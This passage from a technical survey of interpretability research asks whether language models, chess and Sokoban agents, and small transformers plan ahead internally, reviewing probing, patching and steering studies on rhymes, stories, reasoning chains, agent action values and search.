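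Whether the model is looking ahead depends on when it uses the word it has to rhyme with. If it looks back at that word only to choose the last word of the line, it is improvising under a constraint. If the word also influences earlier choices, so that the line reaches a place where a rhyme fits, the model is looking ahead, even if it stores nothing at the line break. The two heads in Gemma2 9B do this over a short distance. Choosing "sun and" instead of "every" prepares for "rain", but the model makes that choice near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's circuits, in which the model looks back as it nears the end of the line, show the same short-range look-ahead.

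The line-break effect in Gemma-3-27B also doesn't establish that the model plans a word. The five heads carry something about the rhyme from one token to the next, but Ma and Rui's patching doesn't show whether this is a sound or a chosen word. They measured only the final rhyme, so their results don't show that the model wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it either. Moving information about the rhyme to the line break may make planning easier, but a model could do this and still improvise the line.

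For models such as Qwen3 32B, the last word's activations might contain more than its sound. Patching them works in late layers as well as early ones, and by the late layers the model could have worked out some possible rhymes there. The experiments can't distinguish a stored list of rhymes from the word "fright" itself. Haiku therefore remains the clearest case, because researchers identified particular candidate words before the line began and traced a link from one of them to a word in the middle of the line.

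### Paragraphs and stories

For longer stretches of text, most of the evidence comes from reading activations. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the preceding paragraph break. In one method, they inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and had it generate text. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the paragraph, which a separate model turned back into text.

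They scored the reconstructions by their similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote. The blank-prompt method scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A blank prompt without the activations scored 0.20, and one that revealed the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. So the activations at the break helped reconstruct the paragraph about as much as seeing its first five tokens. Of the linear map's paragraphs, 76% were at least in a related subject area, but only 3% shared details with any supporting facts.

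When the researchers tried to reconstruct an outline of the whole answer from the model's activations before the answer began, they recovered little beyond the subject. In Gemma 2 9B, they also found almost no sign of the next paragraph's topic just before the paragraph break. The topic was clear at the break itself, so the model seems to deal with one paragraph at a time.

Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about later text, so this result counts as planning by their definition, but stricter definitions require more. The model was answering a question, and a reader could infer a lot about the next paragraph's subject from the question and the text so far. A fairer baseline would be a predictor given the same text but not the model's activations.

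*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) included this baseline. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model than most of those under study, then marked the 23,355 main events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the outside world. At the end of each event, the researchers used probes to predict the labels of later events.

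In all four models, the probes beat a baseline that knew only how common each label was, for at least the next four events, in stories that averaged about 12. Jung and colleagues also trained similar predictors on numerical summaries of the story's text so far, made by a separate model. The activations beat both main versions of this second baseline only for the next event. For later events, the probes may be detecting what a reader could also guess from the text, for example that a quarrel will probably lead to another change in the relationship. Jung and colleagues mention Wu's distinction and accept that such information needn't come from a dedicated planning process.

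They also tried steering the models with the probes' directions. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the direction for events between characters raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. Doubling the strength changed the share more but also made some stories repetitive or broken. In Gemma-4-31B, where the probes had predicted these events just as well, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced their share at high strengths and often ruined the text.

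The result in OLMo shows that the direction can influence what happens in a story. But Jung and colleagues added the direction at every token of the story, so the result isn't comparable to changing a rhyme at the line break. They did not test whether changing the activations at the end of one event changes a particular later event and the text that prepares for it.

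## Do reasoning models and language-model agents hold unwritten plans or values?

Reasoning models can write plans in their chains of thought. So can language-model agents, which repeatedly write an action and read its result. Researchers have looked in the activations for information the model hasn't written down, such as an answer it hasn't yet reached in its reasoning text or an estimate of how good each available action is.

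### The answer becomes readable at the last step

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for early answers in 12 tasks. Three require a long series of steps. In Parity, the model must determine whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times in a string of up to 100 digits. In Cycle, it gets a list of arrows between points and must determine whether one point leads to another. In Subsum, it must find the largest total it can make from a list of numbers without using two adjacent numbers. The other nine tasks range from competition mathematics to general knowledge.

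The researchers studied Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they trained on the 12 tasks by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer and the right format. The second model writes short, regular chains of thought, about an eighth as long as Qwen3-32B's. They expected any plan to be easiest to find in the second model.

The probe is a small network that takes the activations at one token in one layer and gives each possible answer a probability. Other versions predict the next eight tokens or the total length of the chain.

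In Parity, the probe could not predict the answer until the model had counted the last digit. When the 7-billion-parameter model had one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, the same as guessing. After the last digit, the probability was 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The whole string was in the prompt, so with one digit left the model only had to check that digit and update its count. If the model was looking even one step ahead, the probe did not detect it. In Cycle, the probe could read the answer only once the written path was complete.

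This fits how the models perform without a chain of thought. Qwen3-32B gets 80.9% of Parity questions right when it reasons first, but only 46.8%, no better than guessing, when it answers directly. If the answer had been in its activations early on, the model would have had the solution but been unable to output it.

The probes for upcoming tokens also had a short range. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's five best guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. Accuracy held up for longer in tasks like Parity and Cycle, but their chains follow a fixed pattern, so a probe could predict later tokens even if the model had not planned them.

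The model might still hold the answer before it finishes counting, spread across several tokens or in a form that changes at the last step. But the same kind of probe easily reads the answer afterward, so the method isn't simply too weak to find it.

### A guess at the answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found information about the response much earlier, in the model's activations for the prompt, before the model had written anything. Probes trained on these activations could predict features of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the characters in a story and the multiple-choice answer at the end. The paper counts any non-trivial prediction of this kind as planning, but this is only the first of the six tests, and the chess and Sokoban studies went well beyond it.

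Xu and colleagues also found early signals, mainly in tasks that depend on knowledge rather than on many steps. On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe's accuracy rose within the first few tokens of the chain. But in almost every task, this early reading was less accurate than the same model's answer without reasoning. If the activations already held the result of the later reasoning, we would expect the reading to be about as accurate as the model's answers after reasoning.

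So the early signal looks more like a first impression. A student may lean towards option C because it has the right units, and that leaning may predict the final answer fairly well without containing any steps. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the early signal would count as a plan only if it also influenced the steps, as the planned rhyme influenced earlier words in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To check, researchers could replace "C" with "B" in the early activations and see whether the reasoning steps then support B. Xu and colleagues didn't try this.

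Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that a model's reasoning happens mainly in its hidden states and that the text shows only part of it. But Wang treats probe results as merely suggestive evidence about timing unless an intervention supports them.

A probe that predicts the length of a response may just be detecting the size of the problem. Xu and colleagues could predict the length of the chain well in Parity and Subsum, where a longer input leads to a longer chain. They did much worse in Cycle, where the length depends on how far apart the two points are along the arrows, which isn't obvious from the prompt.

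Xu and colleagues put the early guess to practical use by letting Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident at the start. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the Parity questions, and its average accuracy over all 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

### Choices that settle before the text announces them

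A choice between a few actions can settle much earlier than the answer to a Parity problem. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in a 9-by-9 grid world. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it sees the whole grid, writes out its reasoning and chooses one of four directions.

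For 1,276 of these decisions, the researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 different points and forced the model to choose immediately. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the forced choice stopped changing about halfway through. The researchers found an explicit announcement of the final choice in the text of 753 decisions. In nearly all of these, the forced choice had settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier.

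The model is therefore often ready to make a move long before it writes that move down. It may still have used the text to plan the move, since a description of where the walls and the key are can make one direction obvious without naming it. The forced choice also changed six times on average before it settled. The task allows a rough guess too, because the agent can often identify the key's direction. A rough guess doesn't help with Parity, where one missed digit reverses the answer.

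To test how much the reasoning text matters, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The forced choice mostly followed the reasoning. The move from the reasoning's original decision got an average probability of 60% to 67%, depending on how much reasoning they attached, while the move from the prompt's original decision got 13% to 17%. In another test, they added one sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. This always switched the forced choice to the suggested move when the model's eventual move had a probability below 70%, and did so in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 95%.

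Changing the activations directly had much less effect. Steering towards a chosen move at the last 12 reasoning tokens produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases.

Changing the text had a stronger effect than directly editing the activations, which, by a test that Wang proposes, favours the written text as the main carrier of the reasoning. But the comparison is uneven, because borrowed reasoning can run to hundreds of tokens and changes the activations at all of them, whereas the direct edits covered 12. Okcu and colleagues say only that these edits failed to control the action, and that the model may still use the information the edits targeted.

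### A value for each action

An agent that compares its options needs an estimate of how good each one is. In reinforcement learning, the measure of this is the action value, the total reward the agent can expect after taking an action. The fifth test is whether a network represents these values and uses them to choose. The experiments on Leela and the Sokoban agent did not settle this. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for action values in gpt-oss-20b and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

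One of their two tasks is a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent sees only the four squares next to it. The prompt lists every open square and obstacle found so far. The researchers defined the value of a move as

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g)$$

Here $s_a$ is the square the move leads to, $g$ is the goal, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between them, assuming that unexplored squares are open. Suppose the goal is three squares above the agent and an obstacle is directly above the agent. If the agent steps right, it is four steps from the goal, so the value is −4. If it steps down, it is six steps from the goal because it has to go around the obstacle, so the value is −6.

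A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it ranked the best move first.

The other task is WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent searches for a product that fits an instruction. WebShop has no map from which to calculate values, so the researchers estimated them. For each product the agent might click, they let the model continue 40 times from that click and averaged the final rewards, which range from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase fits the instruction. A probe then compared the activations for two product codes in the prompt and predicted which product had the higher average reward.

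| Model | Grid: probe right, action wrong | Grid: action right, probe wrong | Shop: probe right, action wrong | Shop: action right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In the grid, the probe was right at least 97% of the time, while the smallest model chose the best move about 41% of the time. That model often stepped back and forth between the same squares, and it reached the goal on 12.6% of the maps. Luo and colleagues conclude that the agents represent useful values but don't reliably act on them. This would resemble the sacrifices that Leela computes in its middle layers and then overrides.

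### Did the model compute the value, or did the probe?

The conclusion depends on whether the values were in the model before the researchers trained a probe to find them. The prompt includes the map of the grid, and the activations preserve it well. Other probes recovered all 25 squares correctly in 72% to 80% of cases. If the activations also encode the positions of the agent and the goal, the value probe might have computed the ranking itself. The same doubt applied to the probe for Leela's third move.

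Some evidence suggests that the model, rather than the probe, works out the paths. The probe ranks moves correctly even when an obstacle forces a detour, where a simple rule based on distance to the goal fails. Another probe estimated the remaining distance from every open square at once, including squares behind obstacles. A linear probe could hardly work out a shortest path around several obstacles from a plain list of squares.

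But the only baselines were simple rules based on distance (ignoring obstacles) in the grid and word overlap with the instruction in the shop. Luo and colleagues didn't train a value probe on the map itself, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban board, or on a model with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela. On a grid this small, either probe might do quite well.

In a separate grid world with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted a value function to a model's activations, using either the agent's own moves or those of a shortest-path planner as the target. With the same activations, the function correctly predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves in the test data and 96.0% of the planner's. They take this as a sign that the correct ordering of moves is clearer in the activations than in the agent's behaviour.

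Alternatively, the activations might only distinguish one square from another, and the fitted function could learn a number for each square from the planner's choices. The knowledge of good routes would then come from the planner. Testing on new squares doesn't fully prevent this, because the function scores the squares a move leads to, and many of those can also appear in the training data.

### Steering with values

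Interventions can help decide between the two explanations. When Luo and colleagues changed the activations along the value probe's direction, the effect on the agent's choice was small and inconsistent. We would expect this if the probe had computed the value itself, but the model might also represent the value along that direction and base its decision on something else.

They had more success with a method they call Natural Value Transport, which learns how activations change when values change:

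1. Collect pairs of cases that differ in value. In the grid, these are two copies of a prompt with one square marked as open in one and as an obstacle in the other. In the shop, they are two products on the same page.
2. For each pair, record the difference in value $\Delta v$ and the difference in activations $\Delta h$.
3. Find the matrix $B$ that best predicts the second from the first, by minimizing

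$$\sum_i w_i\,\lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert B\rVert^2$$

4. To favour an action, choose a change in value $\delta v$ and add $B\,\delta v$ to the activations.

The weights $w_i$ balance the pairs, and the last term keeps $B$ from becoming too large. In the later layers, using $B$ shifted the agent's preferences towards the intended action more consistently than using the probe's direction did. Random directions and scrambled versions of $B$ did not have the same consistent effect.

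The researchers then used the two tools together at each of the agent's decisions. The probe picked an action, and the learned direction pushed the model towards it. In the shop, the average reward of the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 0.358 to 0.452 over 454 episodes. The other two models improved less, from 0.473 to 0.501 and from 0.417 to 0.458. On 100 test maps in the grid, the smallest model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and the others gained 6 and 9 percentage points.

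These gains don't settle where the values come from. The researchers had trained the probe on the correct values and used it to select which action to favour, so the agent was getting outside help. The learned direction may also encode more than value. Marking a square as an obstacle changes the value of a move, but it also changes the model's representation of the map, so adding that difference might work by making the model treat a route as blocked. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt change may alter more than value information. Their experiment comes closer to the fifth test than anything in the chess or Sokoban work, but to pass it they would have to change a value without changing the model's representation of the map.

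### Does reasoning bring actions into line with values?

Okcu and colleagues inferred the agent's values from its behaviour. They assumed that the agent prefers moves leading to squares it values, and found the value function $g$ that made its actual moves most probable. They also used probes to estimate where the activations place the agent and whether it has the key. The belief-action gap is then

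$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}[g(s_{a'})] - \mathbb{E}[g(s_a)]$$

where $a$ is the move the agent made, $s_a$ is the state it leads to, and the average runs over the states that the probes consider possible. A gap of zero means that no other move looked better by the agent's own inferred values.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The probe identified the model's exact square in 34.8% of test cases before reasoning but only 13.1% after, so reasoning didn't seem to help by making the model represent its position more accurately. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately.

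The fall in the gap is hard to interpret because the researchers fitted separate value functions before and after reasoning. In new states, the value function fitted before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, while the one fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2%. A value function that fits the moves better will tend to show a smaller gap, even if the agent has not become more consistent.

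### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a different kind of value, the chance that the model will end up with the right answer from where it is now. They trained a small network to estimate this chance, $V(s_t)$, from the activations in one layer at each token. Training reduced the temporal-difference error, the change in the estimate from one token to the next:

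$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$$

The factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. At the end of the answer, training compares the estimate with the actual result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

They then removed the inputs that the probe relied on least. Its predictions stayed about as good with less than 1% of the activations left, which the researchers call "value neurons". They measured the predictions by how often a question the model will answer correctly gets a higher score than one it will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons averaged 0.67 over four models and two sets of questions. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52, but question length alone gave 0.62. Much of what these neurons predict may therefore be how hard the question looks.

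A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer to zero reduced this to 20.3%, averaged over four such layers. Removing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons barely changed accuracy on factual questions, though this was tested in only one of those layers.

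This shows that the neurons matter for solving mathematics problems, but not that the model uses them to estimate its chance of success. A long solution gives a damaged network more opportunities to go wrong than a short factual answer does. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou call the evidence preliminary and note that they may have selected neurons that happen to have unusually large activations.

The paper also identifies another small group of neurons, called "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts how much each new paragraph changes the chance of success. In a further experiment, a program had the model write four candidate continuations for each step and kept the one that a probe of this kind scored highest. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. The activations therefore contain information that can improve a search. But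 the program compared the continuations, so the experiment doesn't show that a model does this when it writes alone.

### Was the representation there before reward training?

To show that reward training created a representation, researchers would have to check whether the same model had it before that training, and most of these studies didn't. Xu and colleagues trained one of their models on correct answers but probed it only afterwards. Luo and colleagues and Okcu and colleagues used released models that their developers had trained partly with reinforcement learning. Neither group trained the models further on the grids or the shop, and neither reports the same tests on an earlier version. Dong and colleagues attribute their result to next-token prediction, so it isn't evidence about reward training either.

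Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou compared value neurons in the original Qwen2.5 7B and two versions that different teams had trained further with rewards for correct answers. They trained value probes on each model and took the top 1% of value neurons. Averaged over three layers, the original shared about 44% of these neurons with one reward-trained version and 45% with the other. The two reward-trained versions shared about 38% with each other. By chance, any two sets would share about 1%.

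Many of the value neurons were therefore already there before this reward training. The comparison covers only the neurons' positions, so training might still have changed what they do. An overlap could also arise if a few neurons have large activations in all three models. Running the ablation on the original model as well would show whether its ability to do mathematics already depended on these neurons.

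## What makes a network learn to look ahead?

The networks studied in this field differ widely in architecture and training. Leela is a transformer that learned to copy a search, the DRC is a recurrent network that learned from reward, and language models start by imitating text. If one of them looks further ahead than another, any of these differences could be the cause. A fair test needs networks that differ in only one way, such as training time or number of layers. Researchers have made some comparisons of this kind, but few fully isolate a single factor.

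### Training time

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their Sokoban agent every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes for each copy, because the probes predict the agent's future behaviour, which changes as it learns. They also counted how many medium-difficulty levels each copy normally failed but solved after five thinking steps.

The two measures rose together. Copies gained little from extra time when the probes could barely read their plans, and gained more as the plans became clearer. At about the same stage of training, the plans began to get more accurate during the thinking steps. This fits the idea that extra time helps because the network uses it to improve its plan. But almost everything about an agent improves early in training, so the correlation alone can't establish that explanation. The plan representation does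 form early, since the probes' scores were only somewhat below their final level after a fifth of the training.

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked their agent over two billion training steps. The benefit from eight thinking steps mostly appeared within the first 70 million and grew slightly until about 200 million. It then stayed roughly flat on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. The agent kept improving without extra time, with its success rate on medium levels rising from 47.9% after 100 million steps to 76.6% at the end. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it learned when to stop and think on these levels. It also had fewer failures left for extra time to fix, which would shrink the benefit even if its planning stayed the same.

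### Architecture

The DRC's memory is laid out like a Sokoban board, which may make planning unusually easy to learn. Both teams therefore trained other networks on the same game.

| Network | Memory between game steps | Box plan readable by a probe | Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9): one layer, run nine times | Yes | Yes | 0.8% |
| DRC(9,1): nine layers, run once | Yes | Yes, in layers 6 to 8 | 5.3% |
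| ResNet with 24 blocks | No | Yes, best around layer 10 | Not applicable |

The two DRC variants are easy to compare because both perform nine layer updates per game step and trained for 100 million steps. DRC(9,1), which has different weights in every layer, solved 94.2% of new easy levels, while DRC(1,9), which reuses one layer, solved 84.9%. So a single reused layer is enough to learn some planning, but extra layers with their own weights help. Bush and colleagues could steer both networks with the probes' directions, although they had to make the change four times as strong for DRC(9,1).

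Taufeeque and colleagues went further and trained DRC(1,1), which has one layer and runs it once per step. A probe on its activations had an F1 score of 72.3% and was noticeably worse at predicting distant box moves than near ones. Extra time improved the network's plan. The network also paced, though more of its cycles seemed accidental. The evidence that DRC(1,1) has a plan comes from reading its activations, without a steering test like those on the larger networks.

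Bush and colleagues could read the box plan best around layer 10 of the ResNet and the agent's own path best around layer 16, which matches the order they suspected in the DRC. Steering also worked, especially in the first layer. But Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet solved only 59.4% of medium levels after two billion steps, compared with 76.6% for their DRC, even though the ResNet had more than twice as many weights. Memory seems to make planning more effective, even if it isn't necessary.

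All these networks keep the layout of the board, which seems to shape the form of their plans. Bush and colleagues tested whether the DRC stores its plan as a list of timed actions, such as "left in three steps". Probes for these actions, which could read the whole grid of activations, did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent instead plans in terms of what will happen on each square.

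The evidence was considerably weaker in Mini PacMan, a game in which an agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on it and first looked, as in Sokoban, for signs that the network represented the direction from which the agent would next enter each square. They found few. After some experimentation, they could partly predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The predicted paths often led to a power pill or an edible ghost, and changed a lot as the game went on.

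They call these results very preliminary. They chose the 16-step version after the original one failed, and they did not try to steer the agent. A long fixed plan would be less useful in this game because the ghosts move. In Sokoban, an agent benefits from working out the whole solution in advance, which may be part of why the evidence there is so clear.

### How many steps fit into one pass?

Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If each step of a plan depends on the step before it, and working out a step takes one layer, a 15-layer network can work out at most 15 steps in a forward pass. The DRC and language models can continue the work in a later pass, but Leela can't.

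*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a small transformer trained to find the path from the root of a tree to a given node, the goal. The prompt lists the tree's edges and the goal. The model works backward from the goal, layer by layer. It first copies the goal to the position where it will write the path. In the next layer, an attention head finds the edge that leads to the goal and copies the goal's parent to that position. The following layer finds that node's parent, and so on.

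This is backward chaining, and Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do it deduction heads. Since the first layer doesn't take a step, a model with $L$ layers can climb at most $L-1$ edges this way in one pass. The model also starts chains from other nodes at spare positions in the prompt, so it can work on several stretches of the tree in parallel. This account is incomplete, because the heads in two of the layers don't behave like deduction heads on every tree.

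The algorithm clearly uses future steps to choose the present one, but it involves very little search. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so the path up from the goal never branches.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on general graphs to output the next node on a path between two given nodes. The models learned to do this when the training examples were suitable. For every node, the model computes the set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer enlarges these sets by combining them. If one layer has computed which nodes are within four steps of every node, the next can compute which are within eight. The distance can therefore double with each layer, so five layers can extend it from one step to 32, whereas adding one step per layer would extend it to only six.

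This comes close to search within a single pass, because the model can pick the next node whose reachable set contains the goal. It also shows that reward isn't necessary for this kind of look-ahead, since these models learned from examples of correct next steps. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Making the models larger didn't solve the problem, and neither did letting them write out their search. A network with enough layers to represent an algorithm may still fail to learn it.

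Later theoretical work has mostly studied searches that span several passes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can find the path from a goal to the root of a tree if it writes one node per pass. At each step, its attention looks up the parent of the node it has just written. This is consistent with Saparov's result for written search, because the proof concerns trees, where the path to the root never branches.

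### Does the task determine how far ahead a model looks?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained transformers with the same design on different tasks. One was to continue strings from an artificial grammar, in which mostly local rules decide what comes next. Another was to find a path of four or six nodes through a graph. They compressed the model's activations on the prompt into a code $A$, and its final-layer activations at a later token into a code $B$. They then measured how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other, which is their mutual information:

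$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In the grammar task, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token after the first. In path-finding, it stayed high for later nodes. On the short paths, the activations on the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, which could happen if the model works backward from the goal.

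The difference could also come from the tasks. The prompt in the path-finding task nearly determines the answer, while a grammatical string can continue in many ways. The later activations of any accurate model would therefore depend more on the prompt in path-finding, whether or not the model planned the later nodes in advance.

To test whether a model represents alternative paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave every graph two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the model wrote one correct path, its activations on the prompt shared more information with the unused correct path than with the decoy. The ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. The model therefore distinguishes a second correct path from a decoy before it starts writing. The researchers didn't change any activations, so they can't say whether the model uses this information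 or compares the two correct paths.

They also trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at once, which might encourage longer plans. This raised accuracy on long paths from 60% to 85% and the ratio from 1.45 to 1.82. Both figures were slightly lower on short paths. They conclude that neither training method has a consistent advantage, so the task seems to matter more.

### Learning to search by trying branches

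Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, proved that reward alone can teach a small transformer to search a tree. At each step the transformer sees only which node it is on and whether that node is the goal, a wrong leaf or a node with children. It can go down to one of $k$ children or back up, and it gets a reward only for reaching the goal. Repeating an action at the same node ends the attempt.

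The trained network carries out depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end and then backs up to the last node with an untried child. One of its two attention heads looks up which children the agent has already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. The other makes the agent more likely to go up from a wrong leaf and down from a node with children.

An example with invented weights shows how the two heads work together. At a node with three children, the second head adds 2 to the score of each child and subtracts 6 from the score of going up. The first head divides a penalty of 60 equally among the children already tried.

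| Children tried | Score of each untried child | Score of each tried child | Score of going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | none tried | −6 |
| 1 | 2 | −58 | −6 |
| 2 | 2 | −28 | −6 |
| 3 | none left | −18 | −6 |

The agent keeps choosing untried children until none are left. Going up then has the highest score, even though the second head still lowers that score.

The training examples determine whether the agent learns this last step. Yang and colleagues first train it on trees of depth 1, where it only backs up from leaves. It masters these trees, but its success rate on a tree of depth $l$ is at most on the order of $1/k^{l-1}$, because it doesn't reliably leave a node whose children have all failed. Further training on trees of depth 2, with the same reward, fixes this, and the agent then succeeds on much deeper trees.

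The proof relies on several simplifications. The design restricts one head to looking up past actions and the other to looking up past outcomes, so the network doesn't have to learn this division. In the second stage, only the weights that penalise child nodes that have already been tried continue to change. The proof also assumes that the representations of different nodes, actions and outcomes don't overlap.

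This search differs from look-ahead in chess. The agent finds out that a branch fails by walking down it, and each forward pass chooses only the next move. Its record of what it has tried comes from the past observations and actions it receives as input. An agent like this could explore a maze well but would play Sokoban badly, since it would have to push a box into a corner to find out that the move was a mistake.

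### Do imitation and reward training lead to different results?

A direct test of whether outcome training leads to planning would train two copies of a network on the same problems, one to imitate solutions and the other with rewards for solving them, and then look for plans in both. Two related studies make different comparisons.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B with the version its developers had trained further to follow instructions. They looked for an internal feature that promotes a word the model will write later, then suppressed that feature early on. They counted the feature as planning if suppressing it changed the next token and at least one later token leading up to the promoted word, and the word no longer appeared. If the feature mattered only just before the word, they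 counted it as improvisation.

In one programming task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which meant writing the index 1 near the end of the line. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and it never wrote the sorting rule. The same method found no planning in the couplet about the carrot, which Gemma ended with "a crunchy habit".

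Nainani and colleagues took 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model solves and could classify 24 of them as planning or improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often had plans in the tasks it failed, but they were wrong. When it had to write a formula for the tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. Suppressing the features for the minus sign led it to the right formula. They conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it.

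The examples support the second half of that claim, because the base model already had planning features. The success rates are weaker evidence for the first half. If the base model's six failures had been spread at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the planning tasks may be harder. The tasks were also chosen so that the tuned model solves all of them, which favours that model and leaves out any tasks that only the base model can solve. And instruction tuning isn't the same as outcome training, since it usually involves a lot of imitating good answers.

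The other study changes a network's skill without changing its weights. Maia-3 is a chess transformer trained to predict the moves of human players, and it takes a player's rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this input from 700 to 2500 and removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn. If removing the heads in layer $\ell$ changes a move's score by a total of $m_\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

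$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average moved 0.88 layers deeper. One early head contributed about the same at every rating, while two later heads grew four to eight times stronger. Litman notes that stronger human players also plan further ahead.

His other measurements make it doubtful that the extra depth is look-ahead. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper. In chess puzzles, the solution shifted further than the best other move in the same position by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, so the difference did not grow with the length of the mate. For sacrifices, where the evidence of look-ahead in Leela is strongest, the difference was 0.01 layers, indistinguishable from zero. The later heads may just be better at recognising forks.

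Neither study isolates the effect of outcome training. Maia-3 learned by imitation at every rating, and the Gemma comparison mixes several kinds of further training. Model size is another factor to control for, since larger language models tend to show stronger signs of planning.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

A theorem approaches the question from the other direction, by asking what an agent must have learned if it is good at reaching many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General Agents Need World Models*, proved that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can recover a model of its environment from them. Their theorem assumes the following:

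- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

To recover the probability $P$ that an action leads to a certain outcome, a researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can bet that the outcome will occur at most $r$ times in a series of attempts, or that it will occur more often, and its first move shows which bet it has chosen. The researcher raises $r$ until the agent switches bets. That value is close to the typical number of occurrences, and dividing it by the number of attempts gives an estimate $\hat P$. The error is at most

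$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an outcome has a 50% probability and the agent always chooses as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 for 51-step goals and at most 0.05 for 201-step goals. The result doesn't extend to agents that can handle only one-step goals, because they can do well without learning how actions change the environment.

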